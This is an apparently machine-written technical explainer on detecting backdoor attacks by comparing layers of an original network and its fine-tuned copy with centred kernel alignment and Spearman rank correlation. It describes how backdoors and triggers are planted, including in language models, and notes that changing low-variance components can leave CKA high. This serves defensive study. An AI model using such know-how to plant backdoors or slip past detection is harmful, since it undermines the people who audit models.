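# Measuring how an attack changes a neural network's layers with centred kernel alignment and Spearman rank correlation

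## What is compared when a network has been attacked

A backdoor attack on a neural network plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. Attackers usually take a working network and train it a little further, which produces an altered copy of the original. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Spearman rank correlation compare the two versions one layer at a time. Each reduces a set of numbers from the original and the matching set from the copy to a single score. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and Spearman correlation from −1 to 1. For both, a score near 1 means that the layer has changed little in the respect the score measures.

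### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a class label, by passing it through a chain of layers. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that arrive from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors, write this for a whole layer *i* as

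$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. For inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the activation is 5.5. For inputs 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. The weights are the same in both cases because they are part of the network, whereas the activation also depends on the input.

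A training algorithm sets a network's weights by measuring the network's error on examples with known answers, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this many times. The weights then stay fixed. Fine-tuning resumes training from these weights with new data, usually for a much shorter time. It takes little compute, and people often do it with models they have downloaded. Fine-tuning without an attack, called benign fine-tuning, also changes the weights, so it is the control in any study that attributes a change to an attacker.

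### Planting a backdoor

Gu and colleagues worked with a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added doctored photographs to its training data, showing stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and labelled as speed limits. The yellow square is the trigger. After training, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The network's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the doctored photographs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

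The average partly hides a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a buyer might have noticed by checking each class. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with only 0.3% of the training images poisoned. The backdoored network scored 94.7% on clean images, the same as the benign one, and its ASR was 100%. Some attacks do reduce clean accuracy. WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, lowered a network's accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8% on the harder CIFAR-100.

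Clean accuracy survives because the attacker trains for it. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe the attacker's objective as a sum of two errors. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, the attacker looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$E_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda\, E_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)$$

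and starts the search from the weights of the original. The first term is the average error on ordinary inputs with their proper answers. The second is the average error on triggered inputs, measured against the answers that the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A copy that forgot its ordinary job would pay for it in the first term, so training steers away from such copies. There also has to be room in the network for both behaviours. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, take the success of these attacks as a sign that networks have learning capacity to spare.

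Ordinary test data contains no triggers, so measuring accuracy on it does not reveal the planted behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on held-out applicants. The classifier passes, but the seller can still get any application approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount. More testing may not help. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that someone who can query both the original and the backdoored copy cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. This proof covers only testers who see nothing but outputs. Someone with both sets of weights can immediately see that they differ, but working out what the difference does is harder.

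### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

A paper's claim that an attack "changed the representation at layer 4" can refer to any of three measurements, each of which tests something different.

One approach is to compare the weights of the original network with those of the attacked copy. This needs no inputs, so it detects changes even in parts of the network that no available input would activate. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning and Defense Against Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) uses CKA and Spearman correlation together to compare weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) had introduced CKA to the field as a way to compare activations.

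A difference between two networks' weights is hard to interpret by itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the weights of a trusted language model from those of a fine-tuned copy and ranked every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acted on it. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings that correlated at +0.78, so most of what the ranking picked up came from the starting model rather than from what either fine-tune had taught it. A piece of the trigger phrase came out on top only after Khilar measured each token against a handful of clean fine-tunes, and it then did so in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

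Another method is to feed the same inputs to both models and compare their activations. Because the inputs are identical, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, any systematic difference must come from the altered weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this method to language models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as learning a set of false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and calculated the average difference in activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, the words pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that could see these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing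 ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and an attacker who wants to preserve clean accuracy has a reason to mix in ordinary data anyway.

Activations also depend on the chosen inputs. Liu and colleagues confirmed that triggered inputs activate otherwise dormant neurons in backdoored face and speech recognisers. If such a neuron outputs zero on every clean input in both models, comparing the models on clean inputs cannot detect a change in it, however much its weights have changed. However, the same researchers also built an attack that puts the clean and planted behaviour on the same neurons, so this dormancy is not guaranteed.

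The remaining option is to compare the backdoored model's activations on clean inputs with its activations on triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign network that they had trained to misread any sign bearing the trigger. In its last convolutional layer they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image. This comparison gives the most direct view of a backdoor at work. It can be made without the original model, but it requires the trigger, which a defender normally lacks. A trigger such as a yellow square on a sign is also a visible object, so it will shift some activations even in a network without a backdoor. To know how much of the shift is due to the backdoor, one has to run the original model on the same pairs of images.

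Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks both by how far triggered and clean inputs separate inside the backdoored network and by how strongly the backdoor concentrates in particular channels or weights. They found that attacks that are hard to notice by one measure are often easy to notice by another. For instance, attacks designed to blend triggered inputs in with clean ones kept the separation small but gave mixed results on concentration. Neither measurement involves the original model, so the results do not carry over directly to scores that compare an original with its copy.

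### Why a fine-tuned copy is the easier case

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, one with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 3, the other with incoming weights 5 and −1 and outgoing weight −4. If the two neurons swap places and each keeps its own connections and bias, the network still computes the same function, but its list of incoming weights changes from 1, 2, 5, −1 to 5, −1, 1, 2, so every entry is different. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes.

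Two networks that start from different random weights generally end up with their neurons in different orders, so neuron 17 of one has no particular relation to neuron 17 of the other. *Convergent Learning* (2015) therefore treats finding matching neurons as the first step in comparing separately trained networks. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) still needed this step, pairing up as many as 1,024 hidden neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing networks from different training runs.

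Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because it starts from the original's weights, changes them in small steps, and does nothing to reshuffle the neurons. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured the straight-line distance between the complete sets of weights of image networks (the square root of the summed squared differences). Across four new tasks, the fine-tuned networks ended up between 157 and 237 from the pretrained weights they started with, while networks trained from scratch on the same tasks were between 598 and 812 from those pretrained weights. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, found that copies fine-tuned from one model stay in the same "basin", a region where averaging two networks' weights still gives a working network, but copies fine-tuned from separately trained models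 do not share a basin.

A neuron can keep its position during fine-tuning and still change what it does. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) identifies the token that each neuron of a certain type encodes most strongly in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The token is the same in 75.4% of cases. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) lists the 200 neurons that matter most for each of three tasks in two smaller language models, before and after instruction tuning, and only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons appear on both lists. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a top-200 list can change a lot when many neurons have similar scores. Instruction tuning is also a much bigger intervention than teaching a network one trigger. Matching neurons by position is still a good working assumption for a fine-tuned copy,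 but it is not guaranteed to hold. Spearman correlation depends on it, while CKA on activations gives the same value whatever order the neurons are in.

### The matrices X and Y

To compare activations, one first picks a probe set: *n* inputs that both models will receive. At a layer with *p* neurons, the original's activations fill a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns, one row per input and one column per neuron. The copy's activations on the same inputs fill a matrix *Y* of the same shape. This is the layout that Kornblith and colleagues use, except that they also allow the two matrices to differ in width. With three inputs and two neurons the matrices might be

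$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here the copy differs from the original only in the second neuron's output on the third input, which is 3 instead of 1. If only the third input contained the trigger, a probe set of clean inputs would produce only the first two rows, so *X* and *Y* would be identical.

A score reduces *X* and *Y* to one number for one layer. Computing it at every layer gives a list of numbers called the copy's layer profile. In an early example, Neyshabur and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, fine-tuned it to read chest X-rays, and used CKA to compare it with the original at five points from input to output. The scores were 0.62, 0.46, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.05.

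No one had attacked that network. Its layers changed, the later ones most, because it had been adapted to a new task. Anyone who saw only the profile and took low scores as a sign of tampering would have raised a false alarm at every layer. High scores can also mislead, since a copy may agree with its original on the whole probe set and differ from it on other inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), warns that a high score on one set of inputs does not make two models similar in general, and that scores need context before anyone can interpret them. So if a comparison of an original with a suspect copy gives 0.98 at one layer and 0.6 at another, those scores alone do not show whether the copy was attacked.

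## Centred kernel alignment: definition and invariances

For each model, CKA computes how similar the activations are for every pair of probe inputs, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. Suppose the original gives two photographs of cats nearly the same activations and gives a truck very different ones. If the copy does the same, the score is high even if the copy uses different neurons, because CKA does not compare the models neuron by neuron.

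The score comes from *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, in which Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) studied learning algorithms that use data only through a kernel, a function that returns a similarity for any two examples. They wanted to predict which kernels would work well by comparing each kernel's similarities with those implied by the correct labels. Kornblith and colleagues later applied the formula to activations and pointed out that, with the simplest kernel, it is identical to the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

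### From activations to a score

Take four inputs and a layer of two neurons. In the copy, the second neuron outputs three times what it did in the original, and nothing else changes:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The calculation first centres each column by subtracting the neuron's average output over the probe set. Every column here already averages zero, so this step changes nothing.

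Cortes and colleagues give an example where the alignment score fails without centring. Some points lie at −1 on a line and have the label −1, and the others lie at 1 and have the label 1. The kernel multiplies two positions and adds 1, so it returns 2 for points at the same place and 0 for points at different places. This separates the points exactly as the labels do, so the score should be 1. With half the points on each side, the uncentred score is 0.71, while the centred score is 1 for any split. They also measured the correlation between kernels' scores and the accuracy of their predictions on five real datasets. With centring, the correlation was at least 0.94 on all five. Without it, the correlation was at least 0.86 on four and −0.45 on the fifth.

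The next step is to build the Gram matrix, $K = XX^\top$, which has one row and one column per input. Its entry for inputs *i* and *j* is their dot product: multiply the two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and add up the results. The entry is positive if the two inputs push the neurons away from their averages in the same direction, and negative if they push in opposite directions. The original and the copy give

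$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 9 & -9 \\ 0 & 0 & -9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

To compare the two, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The top left block contributes 4 and the bottom right block 36, for a total of 40. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$, which is 9 for four inputs, gives 4.44. This is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed for deciding whether two variables are statistically independent. Its general formula is

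$$\text{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of *n* ones. Multiplying by *H* does the centring. It works on the Gram matrix directly, which becomes useful when the similarities are not plain dot products.

HSIC has no fixed scale. If every activation in the copy became ten times larger, HSIC would become a hundred times larger, although the pattern of similarities would be the same. CKA removes this by dividing by what each matrix scores against itself. With $h_{KL}$ as shorthand for the HSIC of *K* and *L*, the score is

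$$\text{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\, h_{LL}}}$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel. In the example, comparing *K* with itself gives 8, comparing *L* with itself gives 4 + 324 = 328, and the score is 40 / √(8 × 328) = 40 / 51.2 = 0.78.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes HSIC as an inner product between two centred similarity functions. Dividing HSIC by the norms of these functions gives CKA, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The paper also proves that CKA, unlike HSIC, has no unbiased estimator, which matters when the probe set is small. Cortes and colleagues show that CKA, unlike cosines in general, cannot be negative, because its numerator can be rewritten as a sum of squares. CKA is 1 exactly when one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

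It is hard to say whether 0.78 is a big drop. If the second neuron's output changes by a factor *c* instead of 3, the same steps give

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1 + c^2}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + c^4)}}$$

Multiplying the neuron's activations by 1.1 gives a score of 0.996. Multiplying them by 0, which removes the neuron's contribution, gives 0.71, and the score approaches the same value as the factor grows without limit. Rescaling this neuron can't push the score below 0.71, so a score of 0.78 is about three quarters of the way from 1 to the lowest score this kind of change can produce.

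### The same number from the neurons' side

With 10,000 probe inputs, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries. We can compute the same score without it by comparing pairs of neurons instead of pairs of inputs. For each pair of one neuron from the original and one from the copy, we take the dot product of their two columns and square it, then add up the squares. The matrix $Y^\top X$ holds these dot products, and the sum of their squares is its squared Frobenius norm, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$.

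The two routes agree because they add up the same products in a different order. Verma, in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*, goes through the derivation line by line with matrix algebra. Written out in sums, with *i* and *j* running over inputs, *a* over the original's neurons and *b* over the copy's, it is

$$\sum_{a,b} \Big(\sum_i X_{ia} Y_{ib}\Big)^2 = \sum_{a,b} \sum_{i,j} X_{ia} Y_{ib} X_{ja} Y_{jb} = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_a X_{ia} X_{ja}\Big)\Big(\sum_b Y_{ib} Y_{jb}\Big)$$

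The left side is $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$. The two brackets on the right are the entries of *K* and *L*, so the right side is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Applying this to the numerator and to both parts of the denominator gives the usual formula for linear CKA, in which *X* and *Y* have centred columns:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

In the four-row example, $Y^\top X$ has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 4 + 36 = 40, as before. $X^\top X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and $Y^\top Y$ has 2 and 18, so their norms are again √8 and √328. For a layer of 512 neurons, these matrices have about 262,000 entries each, however many inputs there are.

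The dot product of two centred columns, divided by *n* − 1, is the covariance of the two neurons. So linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other, then normalises the sum. It is 0 only if no neuron in one layer has a linear relation to any neuron in the other.

If each layer has a single neuron, *X* and *Y* are single centred columns *x* and *y*, and the formula collapses to

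$$\text{CKA}(x, y) = \frac{(x^\top y)^2}{(x^\top x)(y^\top y)} = r^2$$

where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns. Squaring removes the sign. A neuron in the copy whose output is the exact negative of the original's has a correlation of −1 and a CKA of 1. The same holds for any two lists of numbers arranged as single columns, including two lists of weights.

A layer's CKA score can differ considerably from the scores of its individual neurons. In the earlier example with three inputs, the second neuron's outputs are 2, 0, 1 in the original and 2, 0, 3 in the copy. CKA is 0.43 for this neuron alone, treated as a single column, and 0.93 for the whole layer. The layer's score is higher because the unchanged first neuron varies more across the inputs and so has more weight in it.

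### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating the four points in *X* by 90 degrees moves (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). All eight numbers in the matrix change, but the Gram matrix does not, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product the same. The CKA between the original and rotated matrices is therefore exactly 1. More generally, a rotation or reflection multiplies *X* by a matrix *Q* with $QQ^\top = I$, so $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Reordering the neurons is a special case, so CKA does not depend on their order.

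The table gives the CKA between *X* and an altered version of it for several changes.

| Change to *X* | CKA with *X* |
|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 1 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 |
| Multiply all activations by 3 | 1 |
| Add 5 to every output of the first neuron | 1 |
| Add a duplicate of the second neuron | 0.95 |
| Multiply the second neuron's outputs by 3 | 0.78 |
| Set the second neuron's outputs to 0 | 0.71 |

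Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves a result that explains the whole column. Filling a matrix with −½ times the squared distance between each pair of inputs' activation vectors, then centring its rows and columns, gives the centred Gram matrix. Linear CKA therefore depends only on these distances. Rotating, reflecting, reordering or shifting all the points together preserves every distance. Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same number, which the normalisation cancels. Tripling one neuron's activations stretches some distances more than others, so the score drops.

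*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that scaling or duplicating features gives some parts of the representation more weight in raw linear CKA, so two networks whose layers carry the same features can still score below 1.

Some of these invariances are unnecessary for comparing a network with its fine-tuned copy. The copy's neurons mostly keep their places, so there is little reason to treat a rotated layer as unchanged, but CKA still gives it a score of 1. CKA would also be 1 if fine-tuning only shifted a neuron's output, say by adding 5 on every probe input, even though the next layer would receive different numbers.

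### The case for and against more invariance

An invertible linear map replaces each neuron's output with a weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs, in a way that can be undone. Tripling one neuron's output is a simple example. Before CKA, the usual measures for comparing layers gave the same score after any such map.

There is a good argument for invariance to invertible linear transformations. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations *X* by its weights *W*. Replacing *X* with *XA*, for some invertible *A*, and *W* with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product *XW* unchanged, so the network's output is the same on every input. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, therefore considered a measure with this invariance especially suitable for neural networks, where a linear map nearly always comes next.

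Their measure was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the weighted sum of the original's neurons and the weighted sum of the copy's neurons that correlate most strongly over the probe inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. In the four-row example CCA gives 1, because a weight a third as large undoes the tripling.

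The plain average weights all pairs equally, which Morcos and colleagues saw as a flaw. They found that many of the correlations kept changing during training long after the networks' performance had settled, which suggested that those directions were noise. Their projection-weighted version (PWCCA) gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the layer's activations. An earlier variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, usually keeping 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the rest.

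Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not be invariant to every invertible linear map, and they first support this with a theorem. Let *X* and *Y* be the activations of two layers with *p* neurons each on *n* inputs, and suppose both matrices have rank *n*, which requires *p* ≥ *n*. Then any measure with this invariance gives *X* and *Y* the same similarity score with any third representation *Z*.

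To prove this, it is enough to find an invertible *A* with *XA* = *Y*. If there are as many neurons as inputs, *X* and *Y* are square and invertible, so $A = X^{-1}Y$ works. If there are more neurons than inputs, adding rows to *X* and *Y* until both are square and invertible reduces the problem to the first case. For example, let *X* have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let *Y* have rows (5, 1) and (2, 7). Since *X* is the identity matrix, multiplying it by *Y* gives *Y*. A measure of this kind therefore cannot distinguish *X* from *Y*, or from any other 2 × 2 matrix of full rank.

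The condition on width is easy to meet in practice. A convolutional layer with 16 channels outputs 16,384 numbers for a 32 by 32 pixel image, which is more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Kornblith and colleagues note that some networks have layers wider than the number of examples in their training set. More probe inputs would remove the problem, but a measure that needs more data than it took to train the network is awkward to use.

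Their other objection is that the relative sizes of the directions carry information. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer learns, even if the next layer could undo the stretch. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar large directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales each neuron and changes how a network behaves, even though it is an invertible linear map.

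No measure can tolerate rotations and separate rescaling of each neuron without also tolerating every other invertible linear map. This is because, as Kornblith and colleagues observe, one can split any invertible linear map into a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of the separate axes, and another rotation or reflection. The theorem therefore applies to any measure that tolerates both rotations and rescaling.

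The argument for CCA concerns what the next layer could do with the activations if someone adjusted its weights to match, while the argument for CKA concerns what training tends to produce. I expect the argument for CKA to be more relevant to a suspect copy.

 An attacker who fine-tunes a copy relies on gradient descent too, and leaves the next layer's weights close to where they were.

### Directions of large variance dominate

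Picture the centred activations as a cloud of *n* points in a space with one axis per neuron. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For component *i* of the original, let $\lambda_X^i$ be the sum of the inputs' squared coordinates along it, which is proportional to its variance. Let $u_X^i$ be the list of those coordinates, scaled to length 1. With the same notation for the copy, Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA as

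$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The term $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2$ is the squared correlation between component *i* of the original and component *j* of the copy. CKA sums these squared correlations, weighting each by the product of the two components' variances. The squared version of CCA is the same sum with every $\lambda$ in the numerator set to 1, divided by the number of components in the smaller layer.

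In the four-row example, the original's components have $\lambda$ values of 2 and 2, and the copy's have 18 and 2. Each component of one layer correlates perfectly with one component of the other, so the numerator is 2 × 18 + 2 × 2 = 40. CCA gives (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

Because the variances enter as products, large components outweigh small ones by more than their share of the variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens if one replaces a single component *k* with random noise of the same variance:

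$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose a layer has two components with $\lambda$ values of 10 and 1. The smaller one holds 9% of the variance, but replacing it with noise lowers CKA only to 100/101, or 0.99. Replacing the larger one instead lowers CKA to 0.01. An attack that works by changing small components may therefore leave CKA high.

The weighting also explains how two networks can get a high score when only part of what they compute is similar. Kornblith and colleagues compared the last hidden layer of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The layer has 64 neurons, but the two networks matched in only about 10 directions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10. All of these directions had large variance.

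### Kernels with a bandwidth

Linear CKA uses dot products as its similarities. One can put any other valid kernel in their place and keep the rest of the calculation. The common alternative is the Gaussian or RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which turns the distance between two inputs' activations into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

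The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With a small bandwidth, only close neighbours count as similar, so the score reflects what *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls local structure rather than the overall shape of the cloud of activations. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs in each layer. If all of a layer's activations double, the bandwidth doubles too, so the score stays the same.

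The choice of bandwidth can change kernel CKA a lot. In the four-row example, kernel CKA between *X* and *Y* is 0.98 with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance, 0.84 with a bandwidth equal to the median, and 0.78 with five times the median. The last figure matches linear CKA, as expected from a theorem Alvarez gives, which shows that the difference between the Gaussian and linear versions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ as the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows. The bandwidth needed for close agreement depends on the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the median distance, so a layer with a few extreme outliers needs a larger bandwidth.

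A very small bandwidth, by contrast, makes each input similar only to itself. Both Gram matrices then approach the identity matrix, and the score approaches 1 for any two layers that give each input distinct activations. A kernel CKA value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bandwidth.

### Matching layers between separately trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for choosing between the measures. If two networks have the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks (CNNs) on CIFAR-10, compared each with the other nine, and counted how often the corresponding layer had the highest similarity under each measure. The networks had nine layers besides the output layer, so random guessing would succeed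 about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Kernel CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median | 99.3% |
| Kernel CKA, bandwidth 0.4 × median | 99.1% |
| Kernel CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, plain correlations | 9.9% |
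| CCA, plain correlations | 1.4% |

All the CCA variants did about as well as guessing, or worse. The gap between HSIC and CKA comes only from the normalisation. Without it, a layer with large activations can get the highest score even if it is the wrong layer.

A further experiment compared CKA scores with classification accuracy. The researchers made networks deeper by repeating their layers two, four or eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had very high CKA similarity to the last layer. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. In the deepest network, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through, which confirmed that the later layers added almost nothing.

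CKA's advantage over CCA does not hold for every architecture. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the matching test with ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. Every measure did far better than chance. Using activations from the end of each sublayer, the squared version of CCA matched 95.2% correctly and linear CKA only 73.6%, although kernel CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 reached 98.1%. All the layers of these Transformers have the same width, and the probe set had 75,804 tokens, so the problem with wide layers did not arise.

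*ReSi* (2024), which benchmarks many similarity measures on a range of tests, found that linear CKA was the best on language models. On image networks, several other measures did well, particularly one that compares each input's nearest neighbours, and most measures passed some tests and failed others.

The matching test uses independently trained networks. With a fine-tuned copy, we already know which layers correspond, so the score needs to fall when an attacker has changed a layer and stay high when nothing important has changed. A measure could match 99.3% of layers and still do this poorly, because the layers of one network usually differ from each other much more than a layer differs from its fine-tuned version.

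## Spearman rank correlation between layers

Fine-tuning mostly leaves neurons in place, so an original network and its fine-tuned copy can be compared more directly than with CKA. Researchers line up a layer's two lists of numbers, one from each network, and compute how strongly they correlate. Spearman's coefficient uses the numbers' ranks instead of their values. Researchers also apply it to lists of distances between inputs, which produces a score more like CKA. Both scores are Spearman correlations between layers, but for the same pair one can be 0.99 and the other 0.

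### From numbers to ranks

Suppose five weights in the original are 0.5, −1.2, 0.1, 2.0 and −0.3, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.6, −1.0, −0.4, 1.5 and −0.2. Ranking each list from smallest to largest gives 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 for the original and 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 for the copy. Spearman's coefficient, written $\rho$, is the Pearson correlation between these two lists of ranks. If no value occurs twice within a list, the calculation shortens to

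$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the length of the lists and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item *i*. Here the ranks of the third and fifth weights differ by 1, so the sum is 2 and $\rho$ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. All five weights changed, but only two of them swapped places in the order. The coefficient is 1 when both lists have the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

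Equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the list 2, 7, 7, 9, the sevens occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. The short formula is slightly inaccurate when there are ties, so one has to compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks directly. Ties are common in ReLU layers, where many activations are exactly 0. If 60% of a layer's activations are 0, those zeros all share one rank. If every value in a list is the same, as for a neuron that stays at 0 on the whole probe set, the coefficient is undefined, and SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns "not a number".

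The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Spearman Dissimilarity* recommends rank correlation when the data can be ranked but have no meaningful numerical scale, when the relationship between the variables is not linear, or when the variables may not follow a normal distribution. Weights have a meaningful scale, and the weights of a lightly fine-tuned copy are roughly the original's weights plus small changes, which is close to a linear relationship. The remaining reason to rank weights is their distribution, because a few extreme weights can dominate a Pearson correlation and ranking limits their influence.

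### Comparing entry by entry

The simplest way to score the similarity of two layers is to flatten each layer's matrix into a list, row by row, and correlate the two lists. This works for both weights and activations. Each entry in one list needs a counterpart in the other, so the layers must have the same shape and their neurons must be in the same order.

In the two-neuron layer from the start of the discussion of fine-tuned copies, swapping the neurons changed the incoming weights from 1, 2, 5, −1 to 5, −1, 1, 2. The ranks change from 2, 3, 4, 1 to 4, 1, 2, 3, which gives a Spearman coefficient of −0.6 even though the network still computes the same function.

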